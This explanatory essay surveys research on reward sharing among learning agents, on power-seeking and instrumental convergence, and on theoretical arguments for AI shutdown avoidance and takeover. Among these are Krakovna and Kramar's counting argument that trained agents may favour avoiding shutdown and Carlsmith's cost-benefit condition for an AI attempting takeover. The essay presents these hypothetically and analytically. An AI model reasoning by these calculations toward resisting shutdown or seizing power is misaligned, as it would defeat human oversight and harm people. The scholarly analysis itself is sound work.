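In the second experiment, agents at s\* did slightly better in both games than agents that shared all reward equally, even though equal sharing gives every agent the same goal of maximizing the total. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when their own actions have a visible effect on their own reward. An agent that gets a seventh of everything anyone picks can find it hard to tell whether it is contributing.

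In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a fully shared reward collected fewer apples in total than a single agent did alone. All seven would have been better off if one had used the single agent's strategy while the other six stood in an empty corner, but none of the groups found this arrangement. This affects the meaning of s\*, because Willis and colleagues compared each group with the best group of seven they had trained, not with the best possible result.

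Measurements from a different version of the game support the same conclusion. In a two-agent Harvest where agents can stun each other, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports an average reward per step of about 0.3 each when both cooperate and 0.06 each when both attack and overharvest. If only one does so, it gets 0.9 and its victim gets −0.01. The individual incentives fit a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is how the paper treats the game. But the total reward is higher with one attacker (0.89) than with two cooperators (0.6), so the game isn't a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition.

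Even equal sharing would not stop the agents from attacking there. Against a cooperative partner, attacking yields 0.9s − 0.01(1 − s), which falls below 0.3 only when s is under 0.34, so an agent would have to weight its partner's reward almost twice as heavily as its own. With a fully shared reward, both agents would get more if one stunned the other and took the apples, much as the agents in the earlier orchard collected more when some of them were out of the game.

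That may not count as success if we care how the total is divided. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents in Clean Up to maximise the group's total harvest. Only two learned to pick apples, while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and the group collected about 40 apples per episode. When the agents instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of their individual rewards, they collected about 120 and divided them fairly evenly. The logarithm makes an extra apple count for more if it goes to an agent that has few.

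Xu and colleagues then varied the weight each agent gave to the others' success, relative to its own, under this fairer objective. With their more stable learning method, the harvest was largest at a weight of 0.7 and smallest at 1. It was also lower at 0.2, where agents had too little incentive to clean. These weights aren't directly comparable with s, because they apply to logarithms and the episodes were only 100 moves long. Still, here too the agents did best when they gave substantial weight to each other's success but somewhat more to their own.

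All these methods assume that agents can see or receive each other's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that assumption. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then uses the prediction to estimate how well the others are doing. For example, an agent that is rewarded for eating apples estimates that another agent benefits from eating one too.

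In Clean Up, such agents cooperated as well as agents with access to the true rewards. When they were also averse to inequality, they collected more, and the worst-off agent got over twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards collected more in total, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent.

The estimates are accurate when every agent has the same reward function apart from its own position, as in Mohamed and colleagues' main experiments. If a neighbour had an unrelated terminal goal, the agent would be estimating how well it would do by its own goal in the neighbour's place, which could be quite different from how well the neighbour is doing by the neighbour's goal.

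### How this compares with the gridworld threshold

In the gridworld, the opposition between H's and A's POWER disappeared when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. To compare this with s\*, we can calculate the correlation that sharing creates between rewards. For illustration, we assume that the agents' rewards before sharing are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and receives a fraction t = (1 − s)/(n − 1) of every other agent's.

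Take any two agents. The reward that the first one earns enters its own total with weight s and the second one's with weight t, and the same is true in reverse. The rewards of the remaining n − 2 agents enter both totals with weight t. The correlation after sharing is therefore

[2st + (n − 2)t²] / [s² + (n − 1)t²].

| Game | Agents | s | Correlation after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
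| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

These figures are far above 0.2, mainly because the two thresholds have different requirements. At 0.2 in the gridworld, situations that are good for one agent are no longer bad for the other *on average*. The agents' interests may still conflict in many individual situations, and neither agent has to help the other. At s\*, cooperation must be the best choice for every agent.

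Ann and Ben would reach a correlation of 0.2 if each kept 91% of their income. Ann would then keep 0.91 from a paid job but get back only about 0.28 from helping Ben, so she would still take the job. The gridworld figure also refers to a one in five chance that two agents have exactly the same goal, whereas agents that share rewards always have partly overlapping goals.

The assumption that rewards are uncorrelated before sharing matters a great deal, and it is false for Ann and Ben. If we give the four outcomes in their table equal weight, their incomes have a correlation of −0.6, because their incomes differ so much when one exploits the other. When each keeps 3/4, the four pairs of incomes become (3, 3), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the correlation is 0. Measured as a correlation, their threshold is below the gridworld's.

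The result also depends on who shares with whom. The formula for equal sharing doesn't apply to a ring of ten players who each give a quarter of their reward to the neighbour who can help them. If rewards are again uncorrelated before sharing, each player's reward after sharing has a correlation of 0.3 with each neighbour's and 0 with everyone else's. The average over all pairs is less than 0.07, yet every player's best choice is to cooperate.

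## Do opposed instrumental values lead to actual conflict?

On the 3x3 grid, agents with independent goals had a POWER correlation of about −0.5. That figure compares averages over many possible goals and doesn't measure actual conflict. To predict that two particular agents will compete, we also have to assume that each will pursue whatever is useful for goals in general, and that they won't find a better arrangement than fighting over it.

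### One goal instead of many

An actual agent has its own particular goal, and a rough calculation for the very short-sighted agents on the 3x3 grid shows how much difference this makes. Across the 81 joint states, the covariance between H's POWER and A's is about −0.0004. POWER varies little from state to state, with a standard deviation of about 0.022 for H and 0.030 for A, so

α ≈ −0.0004 / (0.022 × 0.030) ≈ −0.6.

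For a single random pair of reward functions, the covariance across joint states between the rewards that H and A will get at the next step is still about −0.0004 on average. But these rewards vary far more than POWER does, because each agent likes some joint states and dislikes others. Their standard deviations are about 0.27 and 0.18, so the correlation is only about −0.01.

So for two short-sighted agents with known goals, the values they assign to different situations are almost unrelated. The opposition is a slight tendency that appears once their particular likes and dislikes average out. It matters to anyone planning without knowing either agent's goal, but we can infer little from it about any one pair. The calculation doesn't cover patient agents.

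A patient agent may also have little need to visit the states with the most POWER. Suppose it starts in a corner of the grid, and its favourite cell is equally likely to be any of the nine. If it goes straight there, its route can include the centre for at most four of the nine cells, and it will stay in the centre only if that is its favourite.

In a related question, a reader asked Harris why POWER should be averaged over other goals, when a superhuman paperclip-making machine would seem powerful even though it might be useless for anything else. Harris answered with his suggestion that agents gain POWER on the way to their goals and then lose it. The machine might first turn the Earth into a giant computer, which would be just as useful for making thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils, and then use up that POWER making paperclips. Machines with different goals would therefore pursue the same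 things early on and different things later.

Harris's grids could test only part of this scenario, because agents there can't store anything. An agent that passes through the centre leaves it free for the next one, whereas an agent that turns the Earth into a computer uses up resources that others need and doesn't restore them when it goes on to make paperclips. The reply is therefore most convincing where agents can stockpile a limited resource before they pursue their separate goals.

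### Goals that training leaves open

Harris notes that, given the map and the discount factor, each reward function he drew almost always determines a single best policy, so it completely explains what the agent does. When a neural network is trained, the reward function may not completely explain the network's behavior.

This is why Turner added a warning to Stavrianos's article against treating reward functions as goals. If designers reward a robot for picking up litter, they strengthen whatever in its network led it to the litter. The robot may come to care about litter or tidy rooms without caring about reward. Turner has made the same criticism of his own paper on optimal policies, though he still thinks theorems of this kind are informative about agents that choose by comparing outcomes.

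A trained system could still have goals, even if they differ from its reward function. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what such a system would do in a new situation. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

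Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that can either shut down or carry on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nothing the agent can reach from this situation appeared in its training. Its goal could therefore give these new states any rewards at all and still fit its behaviour in training.
2. Take a goal that makes shutdown the best choice. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to.
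3. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but the other reward many times. After the swap, a sufficiently patient agent does better by carrying on.
4. If there are n states of this kind, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent can stay in some state forever, so that the state's reward counts 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times. If shutdown is worth 0.8 and the state's reward is 0.3, the agent prefers shutdown, because 0.8 is more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the two values are swapped, it prefers to avoid shutdown, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 is more than 0.3. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

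The 90% is a share of possible goals. To turn it into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out any carry-over from training to new situations. We would expect an agent that had accepted shutdown in thousands of training situations to be more likely to accept it in a slightly different one.

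They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that it is far-sighted, that it can't get back to any familiar state, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because if every state gave negative rewards, a patient agent would usually choose to shut down to end them. Krakovna and Kramar present these assumptions as simplifications and ask others to investigate how likely they are to hold.

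### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that the case for AI takeover requires much more than instrumental convergence in its usual form. He separates three claims:

- *Goal realisation*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for many different goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

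Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So the first claim doesn't imply the second. The second doesn't imply the third either, since nearly everyone pursues some money but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

An informal argument for the third claim starts from the prediction that people will deploy misaligned AI systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or has some other goal strong enough to outweigh it.

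He doubts that training errors will be this large, because language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows that a 2024 chatbot could reason about an obvious moral question, but not what an agent would do with real opportunities. A system can also understand what people want without sharing their goals.

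Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is stronger. Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most ways of rearranging a reward function's values. This result could explain why a system intent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why a system would have that intention.

He also questions what we can learn about an actual agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values helping her most. As with the robot and its off switch, 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values put a different option on top, and here each of those options is a crime. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so this count doesn't show that he was lucky not to become a criminal. Krakovna and Kramar use a random pick to try to connect possible goals with likely ones,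 and this example shows why that connection needs evidence about training.

These objections are strongest against predictions of catastrophe. Ordinary conflict requires only the second claim. A farmer and a town can have a bitter dispute over a river even if neither wants more water than it can use.

### When can we rank options by power?

Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A position confers more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and some extra ones.

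He then considers an agent whose goal we know nothing about, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to prefer that position, and will even give something up or take some risk to reach it.

But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither of the resulting positions offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the rest are then equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes,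 the two positions compare as follows.

| The agent's goal | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Get one wonderful outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Unless we know roughly which kind an agent is, we can't say which position it will seek. POWER ranks every state, but it has the same problem because the researcher must first choose a distribution of goals.

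Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so it could not do better in any other position. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. If future AI agents exist alongside many others of similar strength, and none can hope to dominate, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting their behavior.

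Power in this sense needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. They couldn't all use that power in different ways at once, just as the two chess beginners couldn't both win, though each has the power to. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, but leaves others to work out when this happens. The gridworld experiments provide one answer for one special case, in which H never responds to A and so can neither give way nor stand firm.

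### What random desires would favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he might fail and he values the money less than the time it would take to earn it.

He then imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are random. He assigns a random value to every complete course of events, including what Sia does along the way, so that learning how much she likes one tells us nothing about the others. If we compare any two options with each other, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options to choose from, Gallow finds three biases:

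- **Predictable acts.** The expected value of an unpredictable act is an average over many outcomes, and averages tend to fall near the middle. A predictable act is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.
- **Later choices.** Suppose Sia sees one of five prizes each day and must take it or wait for the next. She takes the first prize only if she likes it more than all the others, which has a probability of one in five.
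- **Keeping her desires.** If Sia changed her desires, her future self might choose something that she now likes less.

None of these biases is the same as a bias towards resources or survival. Gallow imagines a game of Russian roulette in which a player who survives a round gets to choose again, while declining to play is safe but ends the game, so a bias towards later choices makes Sia more likely to play. The biases can also be too small to matter. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

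Even the third bias is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. One possible reply is that the agent still has the goal while deciding whether to drop it, and can foresee that dropping it will leave it unmet.

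Sia can be likely to start by gathering resources even if she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Suppose she has 100 equally predictable plans, and 99 of them begin with raising money. Each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 99% chance that her favourite begins with raising money. Gallow's prize game works in the same way. The disagreement is therefore about whether gathering resources opens up more plans than it closes off, and Gallow thinks that depends on the particular decision.

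Gallow replied to critics that any objection should be to how he distributes probabilities over Sia's desires, and asked what distribution they would use instead. He treats buying a piano with savings and buying the same piano with a loan as unrelated desires. If Sia cared mainly about having the piano, anything that helped her get one would be more attractive to her.

A similar choice produced the conflict in the gridworld, where each agent had a separate, random reward for every combination of positions. Fine distinctions between situations thus make resource-seeking less likely in Gallow's model but put H's and A's interests in conflict in the gridworld. We can't infer much about real agents from either result until we know which distinctions those agents care about.

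### When does seizing power pay?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the takeover argument Thorstad criticises, has proposed a framework that puts these costs and benefits together. It assumes that an AI can make long-term plans, act on them and care about their results. Whether it should then try to take over depends on five things:

- B, the value it places on its best peaceful alternative
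- S, the value of a successful takeover
- F, the value of a failed attempt
- I, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- p, its chance of success

In simplified form, an attempt pays only if

pS + (1 − p)F − I > B.

Suppose an AI wants one paperclip and is 99.9% sure that it already has one, so B = 0.999. If it ruled the world, it could check as often as it liked, so S = 1. But if a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of failing, and failure means losing the paperclip, the left-hand side is at most 0.99 and the AI should not try. A takeover would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 0.1% and the AI had no objection to the methods.

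Carlsmith's main point is that the classic arguments assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. The chance of failure then hardly matters, and an AI that refuses to lie or kill can look for a route that avoids both, so even a tiny benefit would be enough to motivate a takeover. Whether a weaker AI would try depends on the details of its motives, including how satisfied it is with not taking over. This agrees with Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power.

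The same comparison applies to smaller disputes, such as whether A should give up its freedom of movement to trap H in the corridor.

### Why not make a deal?

An agent's best alternative to fighting may be a bargain with its rival. Suppose A and H both want the same 100 units of land. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units. If they are equally strong, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a fight. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 40 units to fighting.

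A and H have completely opposed interests in the split, since every unit A gains is one H loses. Across the possible splits, the correlation between their shares is −1. They still have a reason to agree, because a fight would destroy 20 units they could otherwise divide. A negative POWER correlation is therefore compatible with a peaceful settlement.

The room for a deal depends on how strong each side is and on what each side believes.

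| Situation | A expects from a fight | H expects from a fight | A's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, a fight costs each side 10 | 40 | 40 | Between 40 and 60 |
| A wins 99% of the time, at a cost of 1 to A and 10 to H | 98 | −9 | Between 98 and 100 |
| A always wins, at no cost to itself | 100 | −10 | None |
| Each side thinks it has a 70% chance, and a fight costs each side 10 | 60 | 60 | None |

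When A is much stronger, a deal may still be possible, but it leaves H with almost nothing. If A can win without losing or risking anything, it has no reason to offer even that. The resource-gathering agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is in the same position.

In the last row, both sides are too confident, perhaps because each knows about its own secret strengths but not the other's. Together they expect 120 units from a fight over 100. Telling each other the truth would help, but each side gains by exaggerating its own strength, so neither can rely on what the other says.

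Deals can also fail because nobody can enforce them. Suppose A and H are equally strong today and agree to split the land evenly, but both know that A will have a 90% chance of winning next year. A could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight and would demand at least that much, which leaves H with 20 at most. A can promise now not to reopen the agreement, but H has no reason to believe the promise. H does better to fight today, when it can expect 40. People who expect an AI to become much stronger than they are could face the same problem, and so could an AI that expects its developers to replace it.

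Tough bargaining is another risk. A car buyer who publicly refuses to pay more than $5,000 gains only if the seller is still free to accept. If the seller has meanwhile committed to taking no less than $10,000, the sale falls through, even if any price in between would have suited both.

H cannot bargain in the gridworld experiments because it never revises its policy. It can't make an offer, carry out a threat or respond to one, and A would gain nothing by promising restraint. H does commit first, like the car buyer, but the buyer chooses a commitment by anticipating the seller's response, whereas H adopts its policy without considering how A will respond.

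This fits Harris's description of the set-up as a model of the limiting case, in which the AI is far ahead of people. Until then, people can refuse to trade with an AI system, change the law or turn machines off, all of which make taking things by force less worthwhile. An AI that can earn what it wants by selling its work also has a good alternative to fighting, particularly if other AI systems would resist a takeover. But trade doesn't guarantee people a good outcome. If AI systems did nearly all valuable work, they could lawfully buy most of the land and energy, and people would have less and less to offer in return.

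Opposed instrumental values can also matter when nobody fights. If A improves its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the deals that both sides prefer to fighting shift from those that give A 40 to 60 units to those that give it 60 to 80. A therefore has a reason to seek stronger positions, and H has a reason to keep A out of them, even if both expect to settle. Two countries can likewise stay at peace for decades while both spend heavily on weapons.
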